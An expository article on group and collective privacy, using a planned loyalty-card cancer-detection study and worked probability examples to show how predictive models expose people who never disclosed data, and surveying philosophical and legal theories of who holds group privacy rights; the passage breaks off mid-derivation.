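# Group and collective privacy in big data and predictive modelling

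## Individual privacy and the problem that groups pose for it

Privacy usually means one person's control over information about that person. The terms "group privacy" and "collective privacy" cover several attempts to extend this idea to groups with a shared interest to protect and to people whose privacy depends on what others disclose. Legal scholars wrote about the privacy of groups as early as the 1970s, mostly about families, associations and other close circles. Interest in the subject revived in the 2010s, when companies and researchers had gathered enough data to estimate sensitive facts about some people from information others had supplied.

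*Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* (Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an estimate can come about. The British researchers plan to recruit 1,450 people with one of ten cancers and 1,450 people without cancer, and to obtain up to six years of their purchases from Boots and Tesco loyalty-card records. People with an undiagnosed cancer often treat its vague early symptoms themselves, with painkillers or indigestion tablets, so their shopping may change months before they are diagnosed. The researchers want to find out when the change appears, build a predictive model and define a purchase threshold that could serve as an alert. Recruitment runs until January 2028, so there are no results yet. If the study succeeds, a later programme might contact shoppers who cross the threshold and advise them to see a doctor.

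A neighbour of one of the volunteers might never have heard of the study and have told nobody about her stomach trouble, but use a loyalty card at the same shop. Someone who held her purchase records could run the finished model on them as readily as on a volunteer's, and obtain an estimate that she may have ovarian cancer. This example is hypothetical. The protocol does not propose screening shoppers without their knowledge, and it leaves the design of any alert to a future study. An alert might save the neighbour's life, but the same estimate might also reach an insurer or an employer. Either way, somebody would hold information about her body that she never gave to anyone and may not have herself.

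### Training a model and applying it

To train a model, researchers give a computer program many records like the volunteers', each showing a person's purchases and whether that person had cancer. The program adjusts a set of internal numbers, its parameters, until the estimates it computes from the purchases match the known diagnoses as closely as possible. To apply the model, someone enters the purchases of a new person whose diagnosis is unknown, such as the neighbour, and the program computes an estimate with the parameters it already has. The purchases are auxiliary data, ordinary information from which a model estimates something sensitive. The resulting estimate is inferred data.

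Data from a minority can be enough to train a model that makes predictions about everyone else. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation in their profiles. Even a small percentage of more than two billion users is several million people, enough to train a model that estimates the orientation of users who left the field blank, some of them on purpose. The people whose data train a model also need no connection to the people it is applied to. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model of disease histories on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They applied it to registry records of 1.93 million Danes without changing any of its parameters.

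Strictly speaking, the neighbour did disclose something, because she let a shop record what she bought. But she disclosed nothing about her health, and nobody could have inferred a possible cancer from her receipts without first learning how other people's purchases correlated with their illnesses.

### Control, consent and anonymisation

The political scientist Alan Westin gave the control view of privacy its best-known form in 1967. He defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Most later scholarship and law kept the idea of control but applied it only to individuals.

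Informed consent and anonymisation put this idea into practice. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes four decades of privacy protection built around them. Consent makes the collection and use of data an individual choice. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) explains that this choice counts only if a person makes it freely, for a specific use and with full and adequate information. Anonymisation removes the link between the data and the person, which is supposed to leave no privacy concern. Organisations therefore usually rely on it when they cannot ask for consent or would rather not. Research ethics policies, such as Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2), use both.

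CLOCS-2 applies both consent and anonymisation with some care. Volunteers consent to the study and, separately, to the request for their shopping data. If the loyalty card belongs to somebody else in the household, the team asks the retailer for the purchases only if that person registers too. Codes replace names during the analysis. Once the researchers have published all their results, or five years after the study ends if that comes sooner, they will anonymise the data fully and delete any link to the volunteers. These measures protect the volunteers well, but they do not protect the neighbour.

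Consent and anonymisation both assume that a privacy loss can be traced to one identifiable person's data. To ask for consent, a researcher has to know whose data they are using, and to anonymise the data, they have to know which details would identify whom. On this view, a privacy loss occurs when someone obtains a record about another person, or works out whose record it is, without permission. Mühlhoff observes that this view fits the two threats that have dominated debates on data protection: the theft of confidential records by an intruder, and re-identification, in which someone works out the name that belongs to a record in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

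Prediction does not fit well with an individual view of privacy. No record of the neighbour's cancer existed for anyone to steal, and the person who ran the model did not need to identify any of the volunteers. Mühlhoff points out that anonymous records are sufficient for training, which requires only purchases paired with diagnoses. Looking for the one volunteer whose disclosure exposed the neighbour would not help much either, because if any one of them had refused, the others' records would have produced nearly the same model.

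On the individual view of privacy, the neighbour's purchases are her own, and arguably so is an estimate about her, so she could be given control over both. That would help, but she would need to be able to tell which information to guard. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning takes this ability away, because seemingly innocuous data can yield sensitive conclusions. Few people who keep a diagnosis private would think to hide a packet of antacids. Her control also begins only when someone applies the model to her, and by then other people's choices have already determined what her purchases can reveal.

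Genetic data challenge the assumption in a different way, because one person's record can harm someone else. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, consumer genetics companies ask one person for permission before processing a genetic profile, although police now routinely search such profiles to find that person's distant relatives.

### Three things called group privacy

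Writers use the phrase "group privacy" for at least three concerns, and an argument about one often has little bearing on the others.

The oldest concern about group privacy is whether a group can keep its own secrets. *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data* (Helm, 2016) traces it to Edward Bloustein, who defended a "right to huddle" in 1978. Members of a cancer support group, for example, tell one another things they would not tell a colleague, and they rely on one another not to repeat them outside the group. Anyone who does repeat them breaches the group's privacy. Theories of group rights differ on whether the right belongs to the group or only to its members.

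Facts about a group can also become known without anyone betraying a confidence. Suppose a health authority reports that the residents of a small town have an unusually high rate of a stigmatised disease. Even if the report is accurate and names nobody, people may associate every resident with the disease. Wrong conclusions about a group can do similar harm. Helm discusses Linnet Taylor's research on the use of mobile-phone data to track how people move in African countries such as Ivory Coast, where analysts often lacked the background to interpret the data. If analysts draw a wrong conclusion about a tribe from its movements, its members may suffer even though anonymisation has prevented them from being individually identified.

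In the neighbour's case, someone estimates a fact about her from data about other people who resemble her. This belongs to neither type, because no one breaks a confidence and no one need publish anything about a group. No one need even be able to say what the group is, since a model may combine so many details of people's shopping that the resulting set has no ordinary description. The case also needs a different protection, since a retailer could estimate which of its customers have cancer even if the members of the support group were perfectly discreet, and a rule against predicting illness from purchases would not stop a member from gossiping.

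### How the terms are used

The literature has no settled vocabulary for privacy beyond the individual. Taylor and colleagues chose "group privacy" as the common name for theories of this kind, while conceding that the contributors to their own volume differ widely in terminology. They also separate "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' individual privacies, from "its" privacy, which would belong to the group as a whole. The title of one chapter in the volume, by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, includes the phrase "from group privacy to collective privacy". Helm reports that Mantelero associates group privacy with older theories about people who know that they belong together, and wants collective protection for people who have no relationship with one another and may not know that anyone has grouped them. Other authors treat the two terms as synonyms. Mühlhoff prefers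 "predictive privacy", partly because a prediction can harm a person whether or not anybody mistreats a whole group.

Here, group privacy means a privacy interest that a group holds as a group, or that people hold because they belong to a group or because someone has assigned them to one. Collective privacy means the dependence of each person's privacy on what other people disclose. Barocas and Levy (2020) study this dependence under the name "privacy dependencies" in their paper of the same title. The neighbour's exposure depends on what the volunteers disclosed, which is a matter of collective privacy, and she also has an interest in group privacy because the model has placed her among the probable cancer patients.

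The word "group" can also mean either an organised group or an algorithmic one. Members of an organised group, such as a First Nation or a patients' association, know that the group exists and can make decisions and speak as a group. An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a data analysis has put together, usually without their knowledge, such as shoppers above a purchase threshold, who do not meet or make decisions together.

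### Who is affected

A person can be in any of four positions in relation to a prediction. One is that of the participant, who supplied data for the study or for training the model. Participants are the people whom consent and anonymisation protect, and in CLOCS-2 they may withdraw at any time. They do not necessarily belong to the group that the model is meant to detect, since half of the planned volunteers have no cancer.

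A person can belong to the group without having given the study any data. The neighbour is in this position if she does have ovarian cancer. The model would be right about her, but she had no chance to agree or refuse when the researchers collected the data that made the estimate possible.

The model assigns some people to the group by mistake. Another shopper on the same street may buy indigestion tablets for her husband, or for ordinary reflux. Toopchiani and colleagues list purchases for other household members and for other illnesses among the limitations of their data. Such mistakes would probably be common. In the first loyalty-card study, *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis*, Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2023) compared 153 women who had ovarian cancer with women who did not. They found that the patients bought more pain and indigestion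 medicines from about eight months before diagnosis. But this difference was a poor way to tell individual women apart. Among women who had bought any indigestion medicine, a randomly chosen patient's purchases would rank higher than a randomly chosen healthy woman's only about 65 per cent of the time, even in the most informative month, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Mühlhoff argues that a mistaken estimate can violate a person's privacy as much as a correct one, because other people may treat her differently based on it.

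The last position, and the easiest to overlook, is that of a non-member who can lose by contrast with a group to which nobody thinks he belongs. Barocas and Levy distinguish privacy dependencies based on social ties and on similarity from those based on difference, where information shows how a person departs from the norm or ranks below others on some desirable trait. Suppose an insurer discovers that customers who buy running shoes and hardly any medicine make few claims, and lowers their premiums. A customer who buys neither has disclosed nothing new, and the insurer has classified him correctly. But he has become a worse risk than the average of those who remain in view, so he may pay more.

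These positions are not always clearly separate. CLOCS-2 asks its volunteers about cancer in their families, and a household's loyalty card records the shopping of everyone who uses it. The data can therefore include information about people who have not joined the study, such as a teenage son whose painkillers were bought with the card or an aunt whose illness appears in the questionnaire. The protocol requires consent from the volunteer and the registered cardholder, but does not mention consent from these relatives.

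## Which groups can have privacy, and who holds the right

If a loyalty-card study includes details about an aunt and a teenage son from the same family, each could object that nobody asked them. It is less clear whether the family could object as a group, or who would speak for it. A right needs a holder, and somebody has to be able to consent to a use of information, complain about it or waive the right to object. An adult can usually do all of this for herself, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about which groups can.

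Three groups are useful for testing theories of group privacy. A First Nation, an Indigenous community in Canada, usually has a chief and council who can act for it. People with ovarian cancer share a diagnosis, and some belong to patients' associations, but most have never met and no association can decide for all of them. The third group is a marketing cluster that Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson imagine in their chapter of Taylor and colleagues' volume. It consists of men aged 26 to 35 who earn between £40,000 and £50,000, live in households without children and have downloaded more than five unsolicited recommendations from Spotify in the last six months.

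### Privacy among people who confide in one another

Westin's definition already gave groups and institutions a claim to privacy. In his account, organisations need to deliberate and negotiate out of public view before they announce anything. An organisation can decide what to disclose because it has officers and procedures. A First Nation's council can likewise refuse to publish the location of a burial ground. But the definition offers little help with people who have no means of deciding anything together.

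Bloustein based his "right to huddle" on people's need for company. To exchange information, share feelings and make plans, people must give up some individual privacy to each other, and they will do so only if they trust their listeners. Bloustein concluded that the law should protect such confidences, as it already does when it keeps one spouse from testifying about what the other said in private. His model was the huddle in American football, where the players agree on their next move. Television viewers can overhear the plan without harm, as long as the opposing team does not learn it in time to use it.

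Although Bloustein called this interest "group privacy", he gave the right to the individuals who confide. His argument covers a closed meeting of a First Nation's council and a support group for women with ovarian cancer, but not everyone with the diagnosis, since most of them have told one another nothing. Nor does it cover the men in the marketing cluster, who have no shared secret and do not know that the cluster exists.

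### From confidences to profiles

Taylor and colleagues turned the discussion towards this silent kind of group because people who analyse large datasets are seldom interested in any one person. A retailer may want to reach everyone likely to buy a pram without caring who they are. In her own chapter, Taylor observes that anonymity can hide an individual in a crowd but cannot hide the crowd. She describes a project in Eindhoven that exposed people on nights out in busy parts of the city to scents, lights and colours intended to alter their behaviour. Nobody had to identify them, because being there put them in the target group.

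The philosopher Luciano Floridi raised the question of a group's own right in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014), and his chapter in the 2017 volume gives the argument in full. It begins with the problem that there are far too many groups. Any *n* people can form 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one, so thirty people can form more than a billion. O'Hara and Robertson conclude that a society could police group privacy only for groups whose members know that they belong.

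Floridi argues that nobody has to list the groups in advance, because an analyst makes a group by picking the features that serve a purpose. For example, a retailer that wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford makes them a group by looking for them. Grouping them also gives them something to object to, so the only groups that matter are those that somebody has made.

He next argues that a group can hold a right as a whole. A pile of library books will burn because each book in it will burn, but the pile may be too heavy to lift even though every book is light. Some group rights are like the pile's burning, because the group has them only through its members. For example, a California law that took effect in 2015 lets minors delete what they have posted online, and calling this a right of minors as a group is just shorthand for a right that each of them has. Other rights are more like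 the pile's weight and belong to the group as a whole. When friends and relatives hold a private funeral, it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to it. They hold the right together, much as a nation holds a right to self-determination.

Floridi's last premise is that information about a person or group is part of what that person or group is, so he compares a breach of privacy to kidnapping rather than trespass. He concludes that a group can itself hold a right to privacy when the information helps make up its identity.

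This is persuasive for a First Nation, whose history and customs make it the community it is, but much less so for the marketing cluster. The pile of books shows that a whole can have a property its parts lack, but not that a right to privacy is such a property. The mourners know one another and chose to meet, while the men in the cluster share an income bracket and a listening habit. It is hard to say what identity these men would lose if the analyst raised the age limit to 40. Floridi's argument gives people grounds for acting together if they find out that someone has profiled them, but it gives them no means of finding out, and he accepts that they may never do so.

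### Whether a group's privacy is more than its members' privacy

*A moderate interpretation of group privacy illustrated by cases from disaster management* (2020) accepts Floridi's account of profiling but denies that groups need a right of their own. It treats group privacy as the privacy of the people who make up the group. Profiling does sort people into categories, but the paper holds that this justifies a right to group privacy only as a means of protecting individuals.

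Lanah Kammourieh and seven co-authors argue against such a reduction in another chapter of Taylor and colleagues' volume. They imagine a Syrian town under attack. In the first week 5 per cent of the residents flee, nearly all from one religious community and many with a record of opposing the government. Another 10 per cent with similar characteristics follow in the second week. The government can predict what kind of people will leave in the third week and adjust its military plans, without knowing which individuals will go. Even if all residents had full control over their own data, the people about to flee would still be in danger. Kammourieh and her co-authors conclude that the group has a privacy interest distinct from its members' interests.

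Asgarinia (2023), in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*, reaches a similar conclusion using a distinction from the philosopher Anton Vedder. A group profile is distributive if it is true of every member, as when doctors have found the same disease in each patient. It is non-distributive if it is true of the group only as an average or a probability. Suppose 90 per cent of the patients in a group have a certain symptom. Nobody can tell from that figure which patients have it, but an insurer may treat all of them as if they did. Asgarinia also points to harm to a group as a whole, such as stigma. During the Covid-19 pandemic, she reports, 92 per cent of the people arrested in New York City for breaking rules such as social distancing were Black or Latinx.

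These examples show that control over one's own data is not enough, but they do not show that a group has to hold the right. In the Syrian case the people in danger are particular refugees, and in the insurance case the patient without the symptom pays too much. A law could give each of them a claim against anyone who treats them according to a group profile, and this would still be an individual right. The moderate view can therefore still be defended if it no longer limits individual privacy to a person's own records.

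The view that a group's privacy is only the sum of its members' separate rights is harder to apply to a First Nation. Suppose researchers want to publish an account of a ceremony that the whole community regards as its own. On this view, either any member could waive privacy for everyone, or a single refusal would block publication forever. A self-governing community instead follows a procedure whose result can bind members who voted against it and members not yet born.

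The philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen (2020) imagine that a player at the football club Juventus has a personal problem that keeps him from training. The player has his own reasons for keeping this quiet, and the club wants it kept quiet because an opponent could take advantage of the news. The club would still have that reason even if the player no longer minded who knew. The view that a group's right to privacy reduces to its members' rights is thus least plausible for groups that can outlive their members and make decisions of their own.

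### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2017 that even a marketing cluster may hold a right to privacy. His argument starts from the fact that analysts describe people by features they share with others. If one member of a group defaults on a loan, a lender may conclude that all the members are riskier. No member owns the features that define the group, and a change in them affects every member, so Mittelstadt credits the group with an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities.

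Mittelstadt thinks an algorithmic group can deserve moral concern even though it cannot act to protect its identity, as a newborn child does. The interest at stake is what Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called "inviolate personality" in their 1890 essay on privacy. Following Floridi, Mittelstadt understands this as immunity from unknown or unwanted changes to one's identity. He tentatively concludes that algorithmic groups can hold a right to privacy and that others must exercise it for them. He suggests that if groups cannot hold rights, the same protections could rest on individual rights or on duties of those who process the data.

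In its strongest form, Mittelstadt's right would let its holders control how companies classify them. He considers a weaker form more practical, in which companies would have to keep people informed about the groups they had been placed in. Either way, somebody would have to work out what the group wants. Mittelstadt suggests an educated guess based on what its members can be seen to want, such as an accurate classification. But one man in the marketing cluster may enjoy the discounts while another resents the advertisements. Mittelstadt concedes that people who do not know of one another cannot deliberate together, and that a rule made on their behalf may reflect the views of one highly motivated person.

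He finds a partial model in the American class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people who need never have met. Floridi makes the same comparison, citing a settlement for people who bought certain Electrolux clothes dryers, which allegedly could catch fire, between 2002 and 2011. The comparison is only partly helpful, because buyers can check for themselves whether they bought a dryer in those years, while membership of the marketing cluster can change with a birthday, pay rise or download. The next run of the model may also group the customers quite differently. A complaint would have to fix the membership as it stood when the company used the profile, and the company may be the only one with that list.

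Consent is harder still, because it has to come before the use. Asgarinia notes that an analyst can create or alter a group profile in a fraction of a second. The people in it may not know that they belong, and they cannot waive a right against a profile they have never heard of. No existing form of consent lets them choose which groups they belong to.

Kammourieh and her co-authors respond by dividing groups according to what they can do. Their active groups are roughly organised groups, while their passive groups include algorithmic ones and people whom only outsiders regard as a group. Only active groups can have a right to control information, because such a right requires somebody who can exercise it. Passive groups can still be harmed, so they need another kind of protection. Data-Pop Alliance, a research partnership on big data with which several of the authors worked, summarises the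 result as a right for active groups and additional safeguards for passive ones. Those safeguards would restrict the most dangerous ways of analysing data and targeting people.

A First Nation clearly qualifies for the right, while the marketing cluster would have to depend on the restrictions. This has one advantage for the men in the cluster, because nobody holds the restrictions as a right and so nobody can waive them. People with ovarian cancer fall between the two categories. A patients' association is an active group that can publicly complain about a harmful use of data and consent to the use of its own records. But it has no authority to consent for women who never joined, some of whom may not yet know that they are ill.

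Loi and Christen reach a similar division by asking what rights are for. One well-known theory holds that a right protects an interest of its holder, and another that it gives the holder control over what other people must do. Groups whose members have a history together or pursue a common plan can hold a right under either theory. People who merely share some features cannot hold one as a group under either theory, because they have no common will and their interests only happen to coincide.

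The two authors also distinguish two things a group might want to protect. The first is a confidence, which a group has against certain outsiders if all its members know a set of facts about one or more of them and none of those outsiders does. The second is inferential privacy, which depends on how many valid conclusions about sensitive features cannot be drawn from the available data. They accept that an active group can hold a right to keep its confidences, but argue that any right to inferential privacy in a group like the marketing cluster would belong to the individuals in it.

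In one of their examples, smokers with a collective veto over what others could learn about smokers could have stopped the research that linked smoking to cancer. They might have had good reason to, since the finding could raise their insurance premiums. But people who had not yet started smoking needed to know about the link. A group with an open and changing membership has no representative who can waive or exercise the right on behalf of people who will join later.

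Groups can also change from one kind into another. In the early days of Facebook, a user who listed a band as an interest could click on its name and see everyone else who had listed it. Loi and Christen suggest that communities of fans could form this way. The men in the marketing cluster could also form a community if they learned about the profile, and they would then have a spokesman. But he would represent only the men who had joined, who might be a small and untypical part of those the model had selected.

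### When members disagree with their group

Most of these theories assign the right to a single holder, but Anuj Puri's does not. In *A Theory of Group Privacy*, Puri (2020) argues that others can impair a person's autonomy, and weaken her control over her social identity, without ever learning who she is, by targeting her through the social or algorithmic groups she belongs to. A conception of privacy that concentrates on identifying individuals therefore misses the harm. Puri proposes a group right that treats privacy as a social value. Puri's doctoral thesis, *The group right to privacy*, develops this right along two lines, one for the individual as a member of a group and one for the group itself.

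This arrangement deals with some of the difficulties about who can complain. A man in the marketing cluster could complain as a member even though the cluster cannot. A First Nation could object to a study in its own name, and one of its members could object separately. But a member and a group with rights over the same information may want opposite things. A patient may want to give her records to a research project that her association has decided to boycott. A member of a First Nation may want to tell a journalist that the council has misused public money, and the First Nation's leaders may answer that she is violating the community's privacy.

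Critics of group privacy have long worried about this kind of use. O'Hara and Robertson recall the feminist argument that privacy for small units, starting with the family, can conceal abuse, and Floridi acknowledges the same danger in the home. O'Hara and Robertson also quote Adam Smith, who thought that a poor man newly arrived in a great city would behave better if he joined a small religious sect, whose members would watch his conduct and expel him if he caused a scandal. Smith meant this as a recommendation, but a group that watches its members so closely leaves little room for dissent. Bloustein's theory is also open to the objection that privacy can conceal abuse, because it depends on members not repeating what they hear, which may include evidence of wrongdoing.

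One way to reduce the danger is to let a group's right bind only outsiders. Researchers would then need both the First Nation's agreement and the consent of each member who took part. The council could turn the researchers away, but it could not enrol a member against her will or use the right to stop her from speaking to a journalist. Whether a community should have this kind of authority over research is a central question in Indigenous data governance.

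The limit to outsiders does not remove every conflict. A member may want to give researchers a sample of her DNA, which would also reveal something about relatives who have refused. The researchers must turn her away if the community's refusal prevails, but the relatives' refusal counts for little if her consent prevails. Mittelstadt would weigh group privacy against individual privacy and the benefits of the research. He expects the strength of group privacy to vary with the context, but he gives no rule for deciding which should prevail.

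## How a model learns about people who gave it no data

A DNA sample exposes the donor's relatives because they share much of the same genome. Volunteers in a loyalty-card study are usually unrelated to the shop's other customers, and expose them only by helping researchers learn which purchases are associated with which illnesses.

### Training the model

Suppose 1,000 volunteers let researchers see their purchases and medical records, and 20 of them have a certain condition. The researchers find a buying pattern, such as frequent purchases of indigestion tablets, in 16 of the 20 patients and in 49 of the other 980 volunteers. This hypothetical pattern is a much stronger sign of the condition than the one Brewer and colleagues found for ovarian cancer.

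A volunteer chosen at random has a 2 per cent probability of having the condition. If she shows the pattern, she is one of 65 volunteers who do, 16 of whom have the condition, so her probability rises to 16/65, or 24.6 per cent. If she does not show the pattern, she is one of 935 volunteers, four of whom have the condition, and her probability falls to 0.4 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before anyone looks at her purchases, the odds that she is ill are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The pattern occurs in 80 per cent of patients and 5 per cent of everyone else, so it is 16 times as common among patients. Multiplying the odds by 16 gives 16 to 49, or a probability of 24.6 per cent. This method separates the rarity of the condition from the strength of the pattern, which matters when someone applies the model to a new population.

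Researchers can do all this by counting when there is a single yes-or-no pattern, but a shopping history has thousands of features, so they use a program. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, gives each feature a weight, adds the weights of a person's features to a starting value, and converts the sum into a probability. The program chooses the weights and starting value that make the volunteers' known diagnoses as probable as possible. Here it would choose a starting value of −5.45 and a weight of 4.33 for the pattern. Their sum, −1.12, is the natural logarithm of the odds 16 to 49.

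Nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter. In a 2021 article, Mühlhoff mentions the American lender ZestFinance, which looked at whether applicants typed in capital letters and how long they took to read the terms and conditions. The operators of such systems say they do not know why these kinds of details correlate with credit risk. Nobody has to state the sensitive fact explicitly, either. Some American retailers searched their records for customers who had started buying baby products, inferred that these customers had been pregnant in the preceding months, and trained a model on their purchases from those months.

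Once the model is trained, its owner can delete the training data and still sell the model, publish it or install it on customers' phones. In the example, only two numbers remain from the 1,000 volunteers' data, and neither is a fact about any one volunteer. A larger model may need special safeguards to keep it from revealing individual records, but it can make predictions about strangers whether or not it reveals any.

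### Applying it to strangers

Suppose the shop has 9,000 other customers who took no part in the study, and that the condition and the pattern are as common among them as among the volunteers. The shop runs the model on their purchases and flags everyone who shows the pattern.

| | Shows the pattern | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with the condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Volunteers without it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
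| Non-participants with the condition | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Non-participants without it | 441 | 8,379 | 8,820 |

The shop flags 585 people, of whom 144 have the condition and 441 do not. It also misses 36 people who have the condition. About three out of four flags are wrong, even though the pattern is 16 times as common among people with the condition, because there are so many healthy customers that 5 per cent of them outnumber 80 per cent of those with the condition.

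The list can still be valuable. It contains 6.5 per cent of the customers and 80 per cent of those with the condition. A health service that wrote to all 585 people to suggest a check-up would reach most of the patients at little cost. An insurer that refused to cover the same 585 people would avoid most of the expensive customers, but 441 healthy people would lose their cover.

The model assigns each of these people a 24.6 per cent probability of being ill, and somebody has to decide what to do with that number. Mühlhoff calls the step from a probability to a single answer about one person the "prediction gap". This step can be hard to see from outside, because a company may label the output an "insurance risk coefficient" or set up the system to return only a yes or a no.

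The figure of 24.6 per cent also depends on the customers resembling the volunteers. If only 0.5 per cent of customers had the condition, the odds before looking at their purchases would be 1 to 199. The same pattern would raise them to 16 to 199, a probability of 7.4 per cent. Researchers have to make this correction whenever they deliberately recruit patients. In a sample like that of CLOCS-2, where half have cancer, about 94 per cent of the volunteers who showed a pattern as strong as the hypothetical one would have the disease, but that figure would be a poor guide to the pattern's accuracy among ordinary shoppers.

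### Why one refusal changes almost nothing

A volunteer who learns what the model can do may want to withdraw to protect the other customers. For 935 of the 1,000 volunteers, withdrawing would not change the estimate for a flagged customer, because they do not show the pattern and so are not counted in the 16/65. If one of the 16 patients with the pattern withdrew, the estimate would fall to 15/64, or 23.4 per cent. If one of the 49 healthy volunteers with the pattern withdrew, it would rise to 16/64, or 25 per cent.

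These changes are much smaller than the uncertainty already in the estimate. With only 65 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 16 and 36 per cent. Even if eight of the 16 patients left together, a flagged customer's probability would still be 8/57, or 14 per cent. If a random half of all the volunteers left, the estimate would be less precise but probably still close to 25 per cent.

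A safeguard such as differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result. It does not stop a model from making predictions about people who gave it no data, because those predictions depend so little on any one volunteer's data.

### Ties, similarity and difference

The stranger in this example loses privacy because she resembles some of the volunteers. Barocas and Levy also describe two other kinds of dependency, through social ties and through difference.

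A tie-based dependency arises when an observer learns about one person through her relationship with another. Someone who writes to a friend at a Gmail address sends the message through Google's servers, even if she avoids Google herself. A police officer's body camera records the people who happen to be with the person the officer came to see. A tie can also give investigators a reason to start watching someone new, such as a person a suspect calls.

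In a similarity-based dependency, the observer assumes that what people have disclosed about themselves is also true of someone similar. A young driver may pay more for insurance because other young drivers have had accidents. People recognise age as a category and can organise around it. But according to the review in Jotwell, similarities with no social meaning, such as those used in behavioural advertising, may produce no solidarity among the people affected. The customers who buy indigestion tablets share a similarity of this kind.

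A difference-based dependency arises when people's disclosures set them apart from someone else. If something disappears from a room and nine of the ten people with a key can prove they were elsewhere, suspicion falls on the tenth without anyone mentioning him. Similarly, a bank can use the records of thousands of ordinary customers to notice one whose payments look unusual, even if he doesn't know any of them or have anything in common with them.

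Different dependencies call for different remedies. A friend can keep a secret out of loyalty, and a doctor has a legal duty to do so. Loyalty doesn't protect a stranger who merely resembles the volunteers. The man whose payments look unusual has even fewer options, since trying to hide may make him more conspicuous. Barocas and Levy conclude that the best way to limit difference-based dependencies is to restrict mass data collection, because a person can stand out only in comparison with many others.

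One person's refusal to disclose information also protects others more in some privacy dependencies than in others. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test and announces online that he is predisposed to a heart disease. Carl had taken a similar test years earlier and told nobody, but now everyone who knows they are identical twins can work out his result. If Peter had said nothing, Carl's result would have stayed private.

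Munch and Mainz contrast the twins with drivers whose choice of car correlates with how they vote. A driver who discloses both his car and his vote helps establish the correlation, but thousands of others do the same, so his silence would protect nobody. They use the contrast to argue about what people morally owe one another, but it also shows that a right to refuse is more useful against a twin's disclosure than against a model's inference from many people's data.

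### When refusing becomes informative

People who decline to disclose something are rarely a random sample. Suppose an employer invites 1,000 workers to show that they do not have a certain illness, which 20 of them have. If nobody responds, the employer can only estimate each worker's probability of being ill at 2 per cent. If 900 healthy workers provide a clean test, the 100 who remain silent include all 20 who are ill, so the probability for each of them rises to 20 per cent. Eighty of the silent workers are healthy and may simply object to the question. The employer has learned something about all 100 without any data from them or a computer model.

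Barocas and Levy call this adverse inference. The University of Lausanne's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships* (2020) gives the example that people who did not publish their tax information would look suspicious if everyone else routinely did. The American National Security Agency has likewise treated a message's encryption as a reason to keep and analyse it.

A model can learn the same signal without anyone intending it to. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes a health insurer that asks every applicant for basic details such as age and state of residence and offers an optional fitness app. People who wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, so a customer who declines the app is more likely to be unfit. An ordinary model trained on the insurer's records would learn this, and she would pay more. In the paper's experiments,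 people who withheld the optional data could receive predictions almost 20 per cent worse than their basic details justified.

Leemann and colleagues propose instead that the model may use everything a person has shared, but if she withholds the optional data, it must give the best estimate for all people with the same basic details, including those who use the app. They prove that a model can be more accurate than this one on average only by drawing on the refusal itself, and that this one is at least as accurate as a model that ignores the optional data.

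Suppose 1,000 customers have the same basic details. Of these, 600 use the app and cost the insurer $1,000 a year each, while the other 400 refuse it and cost $2,000 each. An insurer using an ordinary model would charge the refusers $2,000. Under the rule they would pay $1,400, the average for all 1,000 customers. But if the app users paid $1,000, the insurer would collect $1.16 million against costs of $1.4 million. Adding $240 to every premium would cover the shortfall, but the refusers would then pay $1,640, which is more than the average. Leemann and colleagues note that many countries forbid insurers to raise the basic premium for people who refuse to share data, while discounts for those who join reward programmes remain possible. The people who refuse may end up paying for these discounts unless the insurer can absorb them or the programme lowers its costs.

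Refusal can also reveal very little. *Transitioning from antenatal surveillance surveys to routine HIV testing* compares pregnant women in Brazil who refused a routine HIV test with those who accepted one, using results from a separate survey between 2010 and 2012. The survey found HIV in 0.59 per cent of the women who had refused and 0.33 per cent of those who had accepted. The margins of error overlap slightly, and more than 99 out of 100 women who refused did not have the virus. *HIV status and participation in HIV surveillance*, a study from rural South Africa, reports earlier evidence that people with HIV are less likely to agree to take part in such surveys. They may fear having a suspicion confirmed or other people finding out.

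Calculating the Brazilian rates required test results for the women who refused, not just a record of their refusals. An insurer pays the medical bills of customers who decline the app, so it already has the data to find out which health problems are associated with declining.

### Why privacy becomes cheap to buy

If other people's disclosures already reveal much about a person, she has less reason to withhold her own data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies how this affects the price of data. It treats the loss of privacy as an externality, an effect of a transaction on someone who is not a party to it.

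In the simplest version of their model, a platform wants to estimate one trait of each of two users, Alice and Bob. Each trait has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without any data, the platform's best guess for Alice is 0, and the expected squared error of that guess is 1. Leaked information about Alice is the amount by which this error falls when the platform receives data. It ranges from 0, if the platform learns nothing about her, to 1, if it learns her trait exactly.

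Suppose the two traits each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Each user can share their trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1, so the shared data have a variance of 2. In this model, the best estimate of Alice's trait from one person's data is those data multiplied by some number *b*. If *C* is the covariance between her trait and the data, the expected squared error is 1 − 2*bC* + 2*b*². The error is smallest when *b* = *C*/2, and the leak is then *C*²/2.

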